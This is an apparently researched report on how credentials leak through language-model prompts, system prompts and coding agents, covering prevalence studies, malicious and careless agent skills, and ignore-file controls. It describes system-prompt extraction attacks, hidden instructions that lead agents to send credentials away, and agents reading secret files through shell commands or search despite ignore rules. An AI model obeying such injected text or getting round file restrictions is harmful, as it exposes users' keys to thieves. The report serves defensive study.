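# Credential and secret leakage through language model prompts, outputs and coding agents

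## What a secret is and what counts as a leak

A credential is a piece of data that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. Passwords are the familiar kind. Programs also use API keys, which they send with each request to an online service; access tokens, which a service issues for a limited time or purpose; and private keys, each the half of a cryptographic key pair that its owner never shares. All of these are text, so they easily get into language models, which read and write text. People paste a key into a chatbot along with an error message they want explained. A coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a developer) finds a database password in a configuration file. The public code on which companies train their models contains keys that programmers published by mistake. These credentials can then appear in a model's answer or in a file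 that an agent saves, and an attacker who controls something the agent reads may get the agent to send them elsewhere.

How serious credential leakage is depends on what one counts as a secret. In a log file, a working password for a customer database can look much like an example key copied from a manual, but only the password gives access to anything.

### Possession is enough

In this report, a secret is a string that grants access to whoever holds it. One common type is the bearer token, which the internet standard *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any party with a copy can use equally well, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Google's API keys work the same way. *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, a guide by the Google engineer Yankulin, warns that a key is not tied to its owner's identity and that anyone can use it. A private key differs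 slightly because its owner signs with it instead of sending it, but anyone who copies the file can sign too.

Credentials differ in how much access they give whoever holds them. An owner can restrict a Google key to certain services, websites or network addresses. Other credentials have several parts that must be used together. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) call these multi-factor secrets in *How Bad Can It Git?*, a large study of secrets in public code. They give the example of Amazon's cloud service, where a sensitive request needs both an access key ID, which has a recognisable form, and a second string, which does not.

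Unlike a credential, personal data such as a home address or a diagnosis does harm by becoming known, opens no account, and cannot be reissued. A trade secret permanently loses its value once competitors have it. A leaked credential, by contrast, becomes worthless as soon as its owner replaces it and the service stops accepting the old one, a step engineers call rotation. People most often confuse secrets with public identifiers, because the two look similar and appear in the same files. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft's login system. The client ID identifies the application to the login server and may appear in a browser, while the client secret is the application's password and should never appear there. Gorijala tracked 249 such public identifiers separately and did not count them as secrets.

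### Hard cases

Whether a string is a secret depends on what a service currently accepts it for, which can't be determined from the string alone. An identifier can therefore become a secret without changing. For years Google told developers to paste the key for an embedded map into a web page, where any visitor can read it. Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, still describes its own keys as not secret because they only identify a project and an app. Then Google launched Gemini, its language model service, and let it accept keys of the same format. In February 2026, Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* showed that if anyone on a team enabled the Gemini API for a project, an old, unrestricted map key in that project could silently become a credential for reading uploaded files and running up charges. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, which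 makes a secret scanner, searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys in this condition, some of them Google's own. Google first classed the behaviour as intended and later as a bug. Its Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026, and Google's documentation set September 2026 as the date for refusing every key of the older type.

Some valid credentials protect little of value. The payment company Stripe issues separate keys for its sandbox, a simulated environment where card networks don't process payments. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a key that begins with sk_test_ reaches only test data, while one that begins with sk_live_ has unrestricted permissions on a real account. A test key is still a real credential, unlike a placeholder, which looks like a secret but grants no access. Meli and colleagues found similar cases among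 private keys that programmers include in software tests. They called these keys valid but not sensitive, and their filters could not always distinguish them from sensitive keys.

An expired token is no longer a live secret, meaning one that the service still accepts. Under the standard, the server refuses it with an "invalid token" error. But short-lived tokens often come with a refresh token, which an app can exchange for a new access token. When GitHub (2020) introduced access tokens that expire after eight hours, it issued each with a refresh token that lasts six months. A log that captured the whole response would still contain something useful to a thief long after the access token expired. A key can also stay live after it is rotated. Stripe lets the old key work alongside the new one for up to seven days, so that customers can switch over without an outage.

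A database password can also be an ordinary word, such as "sunshine". It grants access just as a random key does, but nothing in its form shows that it is a secret. Such passwords are common. *Tales from the Git* (2023) searched public code and extracted 2,093,488 distinct strings that its software classified as passwords. The software classified 425,071 of them as machine-generated, a group that includes API keys, tokens, encrypted strings and hashes. Another 280,750 appeared on lists of factory defaults. Most of the remaining two thirds or so are presumably words and phrases that people made up. Meli and colleagues left passwords out of their study because a password can be virtually any string.

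### Structured secrets and entropy

Secrets with a recognisable form are called structured. A Google key begins with AIza followed by 35 more characters, and *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) searched for Google keys using this pattern. Services add such marks on purpose. GitHub's older tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters, so they looked just like the hashes that are common in code repositories. In 2021 GitHub added prefixes such as ghp_ and made the last six characters a checksum, a value computed from the rest of the token. The checksum lets a secret scanner (a program that searches text for strings that look like secrets) reject most fakes without contacting GitHub's servers.

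A structured secret typically has a fixed prefix and a fixed length, though the length is becoming less dependable. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that one family of its tokens would keep the prefix ghs_ but grow from 40 characters to roughly 520, with the exact length varying by token, and it advised developers to stop checking tokens against hard-coded patterns. The scanner rules in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) require exactly 35 characters after the prefix for a Google Cloud key, but 50 or more for a newer OpenAI key. An unstructured secret has no prefix to search for. It may be a human-chosen password or a random string from a service that never adopted one.

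Random strings do have one other property, which is entropy. Entropy measures, in bits, how many equally likely possibilities a string was drawn from, and each additional bit doubles that number. For a string of L characters, each picked independently and uniformly from an alphabet of N symbols, the formula is

entropy = L × log₂(N).

The part of a Google key after the prefix is drawn from 64 symbols (upper-case and lower-case letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore). Each random character therefore carries log₂(64) = 6 bits, and 35 of them carry 210 bits. That is about 1.6 × 10⁶³ possible keys, far too many to guess. GitHub's redesign made its tokens easier to recognise and also harder to guess, since they went from 40 characters over 16 symbols (160 bits) to 30 characters over 62 symbols (178 bits). By comparison, a word picked at random from a list of 50,000 carries less than 16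 bits.

A scanner has no record of how a string was produced, so it has to estimate how random the string is. The leak-detection code of the programming language Dart uses a common but crude method, which is to count how often each character occurs in the string. By this formula, the word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while eight random characters with no repeats score 3. The score reflects how varied the characters are, but indicates very little about whether an attacker could guess them.

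### Where a language model can hold a secret

A language model produces each answer from its context, which is all the text it receives for that answer, including instructions, the conversation so far, files and tool output. (Here "token" has only its security meaning, as in "access token", though engineers also use it for the fragments into which models divide text.) An agent gathers much of its context through tool calls. The model writes the name of a program and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context.

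The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools, and the configuration for a connection often contains a key. An agent can also be extended with a skill, which is a package of instructions and code written by a third party. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context. A line of code that prints a key for debugging is mostly harmless on a programmer's own screen, but in an agent it exposes the key to the model.

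When a conversation ends, the model retains nothing from its context, including any secrets. However, the software around the model has usually recorded the text somewhere, and retrieving a secret then only requires reading a file. A model can also memorize a secret from its training data. The secret is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are the same for every user of that model. It lasts as long as people use those weights, and nobody can delete it the way one deletes a line from a log. Extracting it is harder than reading a file, because someone has to find a prompt that produces the exact string and then work out whether the string is real or invented.

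### One pasted key, in five stages

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a stray credential to damage into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. This path could start when a developer pastes a live payment key into a chat with a coding agent and asks why a request keeps failing.

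Pasting the key introduces the secret. The key could also have come from a source file, a prompt template, a notebook or an MCP configuration.

Propagation begins as soon as the developer pastes the key, before anything has gone wrong. The key enters the model's context, and the chat application saves the message in its conversation history. The agent tries the request from the command line, and the execution log records the command, including the key. If the agent keeps a memory store of notes for later sessions, the key may be saved there too. The agent then writes a working script with the key typed into the code. One of the failed requests also produced an error message that quotes the full request, and an error-tracking service saved a copy. The developer pasted the key once, but there may now be six copies, most of them in systems built to store and search text, and deleting the chat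 message removes only one.

The trigger is whatever turns a copy into a disclosure or a harmful action. It may be a malicious tool response, an ordinary mistake by the model, or a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. At the execution stage, somebody uses the key or gets the agent to use it, and the damage depends on what the key permits, such as reading customer records, issuing refunds or deleting data. Persistence means that a long-lived bearer credential keeps working outside the conversation, the user's account and the company's own systems until someone revokes it.

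The chain is a threat model that describes what can happen without giving frequencies. Real leaks can skip stages, since a thief who finds the key in the published script needs no prompt injection. The chain comes from a paper by employees of Corvic AI, which makes a product for keeping keys away from agents, and the paper also tests that product. The division into stages is still useful for thinking about defences. If the key never enters text that the model can see, the first two stages mostly disappear, but the fourth remains because an agent that holds no key may still have permission to do something destructive.

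### Exposed, disclosed, misused

This report distinguishes three degrees of leak. A secret is exposed once a copy exists somewhere it should not be, disclosed once an unauthorised party has seen it, and misused once that party has used it. All six copies of the payment key count as exposures, even if nobody reads them.

Evidence that a secret was accessed or disclosed is often weak evidence that it was misused. On June 1, 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, announced that it had detected unauthorised access to the secrets users store for their applications, and advised them to replace those secrets. As Kenney and colleagues note, the announcement does not establish that the intruder took every secret or abused any. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests disclosure directly by checking whether agents send credentials to unauthorised destinations. Every model tested did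 so at least sometimes. The benchmark does not measure what happens to the credentials afterwards, so its results give no rate of misuse.

Most published figures are counts of exposed secrets, not of misuse. An exposed secret can be misused only if it is live, carries useful permissions, and is either sufficient alone or close to its missing pieces. Someone must also find it and decide to use it. Gorijala reports that in an authorised examination of about 2,000 web applications at one organisation, 113 sent at least one live credential to visitors' browsers, and 63 of those sent the complete set of values needed to log in as the application. A complete set leads to serious damage only where the application has excessive permissions. These figures don't measure whether outsiders used any of the credentials.

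Misuse of the map keys did come to light. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays reports from developers, one of whom described $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key. These are victims' own accounts, and nobody has established how many of the 2,863 exposed keys a stranger ever used. Dividing the known victims by the known keys would not give a meaningful rate of misuse, because the victims' keys may not be among those the scan found, and people with small or unnoticed losses have little reason to post about them. Counts of exposed secrets are also incomplete, because a search for structured secrets misses passwords like "sunshine". This is one reason Meli and colleagues presented their totals as a lower bound. A count of exposures can therefore be higher than the number of thefts but still lower than the true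 number of exposures.

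## How often people put secrets into prompts

A secret reaches a language model most directly when a person types or pastes it into a chat, a coding agent's prompt or an application's system prompt. This is deliberate entry, as opposed to an agent finding a secret on its own. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions for an application, and the model receives it before every user's message.

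People can paste a secret into a prompt without noticing it. Kenney and colleagues use the term "direct-paste anti-pattern" for pasting an API key or token straight into a chat. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes a less conscious version, in which someone asks for help with a log, a configuration file or some code and overlooks the key inside it. The two look much the same in a record of the conversation, so counts of pasted secrets combine them.

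Counting secrets in prompts requires access to real prompts, which few outsiders have. The available figures come from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the logs of a security-testing tool, an attack on 1,200 applications, and companies that sell monitoring software. Much of the apparent disagreement between these figures arises because some are rates per conversation and others are rates per prompt, per application or per person.

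### ChatGPT conversations about code

The count that is easiest to check comes from *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025). *WildCode Revisited* uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Of WildChat's 837,989 conversations, 82,843 contained a block of code written by ChatGPT. The researchers searched only this subset, which they named WildCode.

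The researchers first searched for patterns, such as strings that start with SECRET or CLIENT_SECRET, and found matches in 1,380 conversations. Many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in. To remove them, the researchers trained a small classifier on 100,000 synthetic strings, half imitating real keys and half imitating placeholders. The classifier uses 43 features of a string, of which the proportion of digits and the entropy matter most. After this filtering, 209 conversations remained. The researchers read these and judged that 111 contained actual secrets. They then compared the model's output with the user's text to see where each secret had come from, and attributed it to the user in 84 conversations. Some people had repeated the same key and prompt in several conversations, so those 84 contained only 34 distinct keys.

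| What one counts | Number | Share of 82,843 coding conversations | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that match a pattern | 1,380 | 1.67% | 60 |
| Conversations left after the classifier | 209 | 0.25% | 396 |
| Conversations with a secret confirmed by hand | 111 | 0.13% | 746 |
| Conversations where the user supplied the secret | 84 | 0.10% | 986 |
| Distinct keys that users supplied | 34 | 0.04% | 2,437 |

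A monitoring program that stopped at the pattern search would have reported 16 times the rate at which users actually supplied secrets. Which of the last two rows to use depends on the purpose. A company cleaning its stored conversations has 84 to deal with, while the owners of the keys have 34 to replace. Dividing by all of WildChat gives about 1 conversation in 10,000, but this is a minimum because nobody searched the other 755,146 conversations. The paper doesn't give the number of users, so a rate per person can't be calculated from it.

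The count of 34 keys is also small enough that another sample of the same size could easily contain 25 or 45. The method probably missed some keys too. The classifier was right on 99.71% of synthetic test strings, but the researchers caution that real strings may be harder. They describe checking by hand only the 209 conversations that the classifier kept, so a real key that it misclassified as a placeholder would not have been counted. The search also covered only conversations with generated code, so it would have missed a key in a pasted error log if ChatGPT answered in plain prose.

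The researchers did not publish the keys because some were still in use when they wrote the paper, more than a year after the last conversation in the collection. At least some users had therefore not disabled the keys they pasted. The paper does not give the number of keys still in use.

### Security testers and their agents

People who test computer systems for weaknesses paste secrets more often, at least per session. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) analysed logs from CAI, an open-source agent that runs security tools on a user's instructions. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the agent sent its developer, Alias Robotics, 230,935 session logs containing 26,027,742 user prompts. A scan for known credential formats, followed by an entropy filter to discard obvious fakes, found a pasted credential in 1,059 sessions (0.46%).

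| Type of credential | Distinct values | Sessions | Usernames |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Web Tokens | 322 | 572 | 104 |
| OpenAI project keys | 232 | 256 | 112 |
| Google API keys | 97 | 112 | 38 |
| Amazon access keys | 34 | 37 | 8 |
| GitHub personal access tokens | 12 | 17 | 4 |

A JSON Web Token is a signed string that websites commonly issue to users when they log in. The number of usernames only roughly indicates the number of people, because many machines share a name such as "root". Adding up the rows could count the same session more than once, because a single session may contain several types.

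Mayoral-Vilches reproduces a typical example of credentials pasted into an agent, with the keys blanked out. It consists of three lines from an environment file, the plain-text file in which developers keep a program's settings. The lines assign an Anthropic key, an OpenAI key and a GitHub token. The user usually adds only a short instruction, such as to continue from a failed run, and the agent uses the credential in its next tool call. ChatGPT can usually find a mistake in code without the real key, but an agent that has to call a paid service needs some way to authenticate, and pasting the key is the quickest. Even careful people might therefore paste more secrets into agents than into chatbots.

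But security testers are a poor guide to other users of agents, because handling other people's credentials is part of their work. Most of the JSON Web Tokens came from web requests that testers had captured with Burp Suite, a program for inspecting traffic, and pasted whole. Some of these tokens may belong to test accounts or may have expired within the hour. Some API keys came from web pages that the agent itself had scraped, so nobody entered them deliberately. Leaving out every session that contained a JSON Web Token gives a cautious figure of 487 sessions, or 0.21%, for API keys and similar long-lived credentials. About 68,000 other sessions ran under "root" or an unidentified name, often on automated systems where nobody was there to paste anything, and including them lowers the percentage.

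Mayoral-Vilches writes in the abstract that operators "routinely paste live credentials", but the data only weakly support the words "routinely" and "live". One session in 218 is hardly routine, and the strings were counted by their format, without testing whether a service still accepted them. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it hosts its own security models and the paper recommends privately hosted models as the remedy. Mayoral-Vilches also writes in the abstract that users knew the company was logging their prompts, but logging is on by default, so some may not have known. Users who turned it off do not appear in the data.

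The comparison with ChatGPT changes if secrets are counted per prompt instead of per session. The testers' rate per session is about four and a half times the rate in WildCode, but their sessions average about 113 prompts, while Mayoral-Vilches gives an average of 2.52 for WildChat conversations. If each affected conversation or session contained only one prompt with a secret, the rate would be roughly one prompt in 2,500 for WildCode and one in 24,600 for the CAI logs, or about a tenth of WildCode's rate. This assumption understates the testers' rate, because some pasted the same secret repeatedly. One GitHub token appears 1,023 times in three sessions of a single user. Without a count of affected prompts, one cannot say which group pastes secrets more often per prompt.

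Ordinary programmers would be a better population to study. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, with more than 229,000 prompts, from developers who had agreed to log their work in public repositories. Before releasing the data, they ran a secret scanner over it and removed the credentials it found, so a search of the released data cannot recover the original rate of secrets in prompts. The sessions average about 13 prompts, another example of why a per-session rate means little without the session length.

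### Keys in system prompts

Developers also write secrets into system prompts, and a secret entered there once can affect every user of the application. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the system prompts of 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each application a set of adversarial queries, repeating each query ten times. Where they could, they asked the developer to confirm that the output was the real system prompt. Otherwise, they accepted the output only if at least seven of the ten answers had consistent content and two researchers agreed.

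By this standard they extracted the prompts of 1,064 applications, or 89%. The prompts of about 17 of these applications (1.6%) contained what the researchers call access secrets. This category is somewhat too broad for this report, because it includes private API addresses and system identifiers as well as API keys.

In one clear case, the developer of a popular travel-planning application had put a key for Amap, a Chinese map service, into the system prompt so that the model could request routes. Yang and colleagues do not report testing the key, but the developer invalidated it after they disclosed the leak, which suggests it had worked until then.

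The 1.6% figure is a rate per application, and a developer may write a system prompt once and leave it unchanged for months. Comparing it with the 0.1% figure for ChatGPT users therefore doesn't show that developers paste secrets 16 times as often. Anyone who can talk to an application may be able to extract a key from its system prompt, whereas a key in a private chat is exposed to the provider's systems and perhaps to nobody else. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction not to reveal them.

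### Workplace monitoring

Employers became concerned about what staff paste into chatbots in 2023, when Samsung employees put internal source code into ChatGPT. *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans* (2026) mentions the widespread company bans that followed such incidents. The Samsung case is remembered as a leak of company information rather than credentials, and most workplace figures published since then also cover company information in general. These figures come largely from firms that sell protection against such leaks.

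Netskope sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing text and blocks, masks or reports sensitive content. According to its 2026 Cloud and Threat Report, the average customer organisation in 2025 sent about 18,000 prompts to generative AI applications per month and had 223 violations of its data policies in those applications. Source code accounted for 42% of violations, regulated data such as health records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. The report lists passwords and keys as another common type without giving their share, which can be at most about 10%.

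In a later Netskope report covering June 2025 to July 2026, passwords and keys made up 10% of "upstream" violations, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Netskope (2026) uses "upstream" for cases where users or agents send sensitive data to a third party, so software, rather than a person, may have sent some of these secrets. IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double* reports that upstream violations were 8,752 of every 10,000 AI alerts. Passwords and keys would then account for roughly 9% of alerts. This is not a rate per prompt, because alerts include only events that the product has flagged.

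The 2025 figures suggest that roughly one prompt in 800 contains a secret, since 10% of the 223 monthly violations is about 22, out of 18,000 prompts. The true rate could be much higher, because Netskope found that half of organisations lacked enforceable data policies for AI applications, so many secrets pasted there would have raised no alert. It could also be much lower if many alerts were false, and Netskope does not give the proportion that were. In WildCode, only 8% of the pattern matches were confirmed by hand. If Netskope's alerts were equally unreliable, which is a pessimistic assumption about a commercial product, the rate would be closer to one prompt in 10,000.

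Harmonic Security, which sells software that monitors AI use in the browser, has published several broader figures:

- Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) relays its finding that 8.5% of employees' prompts posed a potential security risk. Access keys and proprietary source code together made up 5.6% of those, which comes to about one prompt in 210. Most of that could be source code. Some credentials may also sit in the separate category for customer data, which included "authentication information".
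- In Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025), which covers the second quarter of 2025, 4.37% of a million prompts contained sensitive content, as did nearly 22% of 20,000 uploaded files.
- For 2025 as a whole, SecurityBrief US reports 579,000 sensitive prompts out of 22.4 million, or 2.6%. Access keys appear in the list of categories without a percentage.

The fall from 8.5% to 2.6% is more likely due to changes in samples and definitions than to employees becoming that much more careful. Uploaded files deserve more attention than they get, since they were about five times as likely as prompts to contain something sensitive, and keys are usually kept in configuration files.

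Definitions matter even more when comparing figures from different companies. Cyberhaven, another seller of data security software, studied 222 companies for its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) and found sensitive data in 39.7% of interactions with AI tools, 15 times Harmonic's figure for the same year. Cyberhaven counts whatever its customers have marked as sensitive, but excludes customers who mark everything. Nobody can derive a rate of pasted passwords from this figure.

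Surveys measure the share of people rather than prompts, and their percentages are even higher. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 43% of 6,500 people polled in seven countries said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. In Netskope's data, 3% of AI users in the average organisation committed a detected violation in a given month. Both numbers could be right, because a person who shares sensitive information twice a year can truthfully say yes in a survey and still go unflagged in most months. The survey did not separate credentials from other sensitive information.

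### The rate that the evidence supports

A reasonable estimate is that people who asked ChatGPT for code in 2023 and 2024 supplied a recognisable secret in about 1 conversation in 1,000. The rate for secrets of every kind is probably higher. For security testers using an agent, the rate is roughly 1 session in 200 to 1 in 500, which should not be applied to other programmers. For office workers in general, the vendors' figures are consistent with anything from about 1 prompt in 800 to well under 1 in 10,000, and none of these figures has a published manual check.

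The largest downward bias comes from missing passwords that people make up. WildCode's classifier learned to treat the word "password" as a placeholder and relied heavily on digits and entropy, so it would probably have discarded a real password such as "sunshine". The credential types in the CAI logs are also all structured, although security testers must handle ordinary passwords constantly. Upward bias comes mainly from counting strings without testing whether they are working credentials.

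Habits have also changed since WildChat's data collection ended in May 2024, which could have raised or lowered the rate. Users don't have to paste as much when an agent can open their project's files, but they have a new reason to give the agent a key, because it can now use one.

Small risks per conversation add up for heavy users. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026*, based on data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai acquired, reports an average of 36 AI conversations per workplace user and at least 144 for the top 5%. If all of these were coding conversations and each independently carried WildCode's 1 in 986 risk, the average user would have a 3.6% chance of having pasted a secret at least once, and a user with 144 conversations would have a 14% chance. These figures are too high because the same keys recurred in WildCode, where 84 conversations contained only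 34 distinct keys. Using the rate per distinct key lowers the figures to about 1.5% and 6%.

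## How coding agents take in secrets nobody gave them

A developer who never pastes a key into a prompt can still send one to a model, because a coding agent gathers much of its context on its own. In unrequested intake, a tool reads a secret into the context without anyone choosing to share it with the model, even if the developer stored the secret on the machine and asked for the task. Most coding agents use a model that another company hosts, so the secret usually leaves the developer's machine as soon as the agent reads it.

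### From the machine to the context

The simplest route is an environment file, usually named .env. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a typical case, in which a developer asks an agent to connect a program to an online service and the agent opens .env to find what the program calls its key. The name and the live key are normally on the same line, so the model gets both. Agents have many innocent reasons to open these files, because they hold harmless settings as well as cloud access tokens, as Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos* points out.

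For *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) planted realistic fake secrets where six open-source projects keep their credentials, then logged everything that Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex (OpenAI's) sent to their makers. When the prompt asked for help setting up the project, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. That prompt encourages an agent to read configuration files, but when Roleke let the agents invent their own task, every agent still sent at least one secret from five of the six projects. A request to add a small feature gave similar results. The test was small, the models date from 2025, and Roleke's company sells a gateway that intercepts secrets. Still, logging outgoing traffic is a direct way to measure what agents take in, and Roleke published the code and data.

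Secrets can also come from environment variables, named values that the operating system keeps for a running program. Trend Micro warns that every child process inherits them. A shell that an agent starts therefore often has the credentials in the developer's own shell. A single command prints every variable, and an agent might run it just to check one harmless setting.

Ordinary command output is harder to anticipate. A build script may print its configuration before it starts, and a list of running processes may include a password that someone passed on the command line. Error messages can be worse. In a penetration test, human testers at SRLabs sent a malformed request to a web server and got back a debugging page with the administrator's username and password, which the application kept in environment variables. An agent investigating a failed request would receive the same page as tool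 output.

Agents can also take in secrets from tool configuration files. An MCP server uses the key in the configuration file without passing it to the model, so the agent takes in the key only if it opens the file, for example to repair a broken connection. File permissions may not prevent this. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that on a Mac, the desktop version of Claude kept such a file with permissions that let any user or process read it. Netwrix cites a Trend Micro finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP server implementations recommended storing credentials in plain text.

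Developers sometimes paste a live key into an agent's instruction file, which the agent loads when it starts work. According to Radware's *The New .env*, in two thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. The developer who pasted the key shared it deliberately, but when a colleague later opens the project with an agent, the agent loads the key without the colleague having chosen to share it.

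### Skills that print credentials

The most detailed evidence on command output comes from Chen and colleagues' April 2026 study of agent skills. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a snapshot of SkillsMP, an open marketplace. A keyword search of the code and descriptions found 8,679 skills that mentioned credentials. From these, they kept 3,156 candidates whose code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data, or whose descriptions contained suspicious language, such as "send" close to "token".

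They ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container and supplied fake credentials through environment variables, configuration files and the skill's documented settings. Each credential carried a marker unique to the skill so they could trace it. They ran each skill three times on a task that matched its advertised purpose and three times on content containing a hidden hostile instruction. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in two of the three normal runs or in any of the hostile ones.

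Three researchers then compared the behaviour of each of the remaining 1,427 skills with its stated purpose, because a skill that sends a key to the service it says it uses is working properly. They cleared 907 skills and confirmed leaks in the other 520, or 3.1% of the sample. They attributed the leaks in 437 skills to carelessness and in 83 to malice, and sorted 1,708 separate issues into ten patterns.

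| Origin | Pattern | Typical form | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Information exposure | Debug output and logs | 1,007 |
| Carelessness | Hardcoded credentials | Keys typed into code or documentation | 249 |
| Carelessness | Insecure storage | Passwords in command-line arguments | 110 |
| Carelessness | Artifact leakage | Keys in temporary files or shell history | 5 |
| Malice | Remote exploitation | Backdoors | 176 |
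| Malice | Defense evasion | Encoding that hides what the code does | 116 |
| Malice | Credential compromise | Theft of variables or private keys | 28 |
| Malice | Data exfiltration | Keyloggers | 12 |
| Malice | Resource hijacking | Cryptocurrency mining | 4 |
| Malice | Persistence | Regular contact with an attacker's server | 1 |

The total of 1,708 is not a count of leaked credentials, since a cryptocurrency miner, for example, need not leak any.

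Information exposure is so common because agent frameworks feed printed output into the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace, for example, printed the user's access and refresh tokens. The program needed both tokens to work, but printing them also put them in the model's context. Anyone able to talk to the agent could then ask it to show them.

Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the 1,371 careless issues to debug logging, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. The category they counted, information exposure, is slightly wider than debug logging because it includes credentials in responses from online services. The result is similar when counting skills instead of issues, with information exposure in 352 of the 437 careless skills.

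In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the leak involved both the code and the written instructions. One skill was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. Many legitimate skills also read a credential and send it to a server, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether this is a leak. The reviewer also has to read the description and notice that a weather forecast doesn't require the user's credentials.

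Chen and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that these cases can be detected only by analysing code and prose together. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates triggered both the code filter and the prose filter, so at least 286 of the 397 skills entered the study after triggering only one. A scanner can find a line that prints a token without reading any prose. But the code filter flagged 2,958 skills, and the researchers confirmed leaks in at most 520 of them, so the prose is needed mainly to separate leaks from legitimate uses.

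The paper's figure for skills that leak during normal execution, 466 of 520 (89.6%), is also too high. Only 283 (54%) leaked in at least two of their three normal runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one, and qualified only because of the runs with hostile instructions, which are themselves a method of theft.

The 3.1% is a share of published skills that counts each skill equally, regardless of how many people install it, so it doesn't measure the chance that a particular user's agent will take in a secret. It probably understates the share of skills on SkillsMP that leak secrets, because the code analysis did not follow secrets that a program copied between variables, and each container ran for at most two minutes.

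Fixing a leaky skill does not fix its copies. Developers distribute skills largely through code repositories, where anyone can make a fork, an independent copy of the project. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers repaired 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. Chen and colleagues describe these credentials as still active but do not report testing whether any service accepted them. Rotating the credentials is the better repair, but it does not fix a faulty print statement, and a fork that still has one will expose the next user's key too.

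### The missing configuration file

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article from November, reports that an AI coding assistant exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's variables instead. The headline also describes an assistant admitting that it leaked production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions.

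The behaviour is plausible, because environment variables are the obvious place to look for a setting when the file is missing, but the evidence for the story is weak. No first-hand account from the affected organisation appears to be public, and no second outlet seems to have confirmed it. TechRadar tagged the article with AI Scout, a product of the security company NordLayer, so the story may have come from a vendor with an interest in publicising it. The assistant's confession is weak evidence, since a model can write a convincing account of something that never happened. A log of the commands it ran would be much better. It is also unclear from the word "leaked" whether any outsider saw the passwords or only the model's provider received them.

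### Ignore files, deny rules and instructions

An ignore file lists the files that an agent's tools should not access. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ignores .env files by default, but its *Ignore files* page warns that terminal commands and MCP tools run outside these controls and may still read an ignored file. A user of a December 2025 version reported in *env Content is Being Captured With Command* that the agent read .env through a command whenever it needed a value. Replies on Cursor's forum call this a known limitation and recommend approving every terminal command by hand. This advice is not entirely reliable, because a reply to *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions* tells users to keep the "Ask Every Time" setting on for this purpose, while a reply to *Security/Privacy issue* tells them to keep it off.

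An agent's search tool can also expose files that an ignore file is meant to block. In *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, a user tested a February 2026 version of Cursor on the folder where private login keys are usually kept. The ignore file blocked the agent's file-reading tool and inconsistently blocked its terminal commands, but it did not block text search. This is one user's test of one version, and Cursor may have fixed the search tool since.

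It is hard to stop an agent from reading secrets through the shell because the shell can run any program. The agent's own software can check each path before its file-reading tool opens it, but a program run in the shell opens files directly through the operating system. Blocking particular commands doesn't help much, since dozens of standard programs can display a file and an agent can write another in one line of Python.

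Developers can also misjudge what an ignore file does, because the same file has different effects in different products. Cursor excludes anything listed in .gitignore, the file that tells the version-control program Git what to leave out of a repository. Docker's agent hides those files from listings and searches, but its reading tool can still open them. To block access, the developer has to list them in a separate file, .agentsignore.

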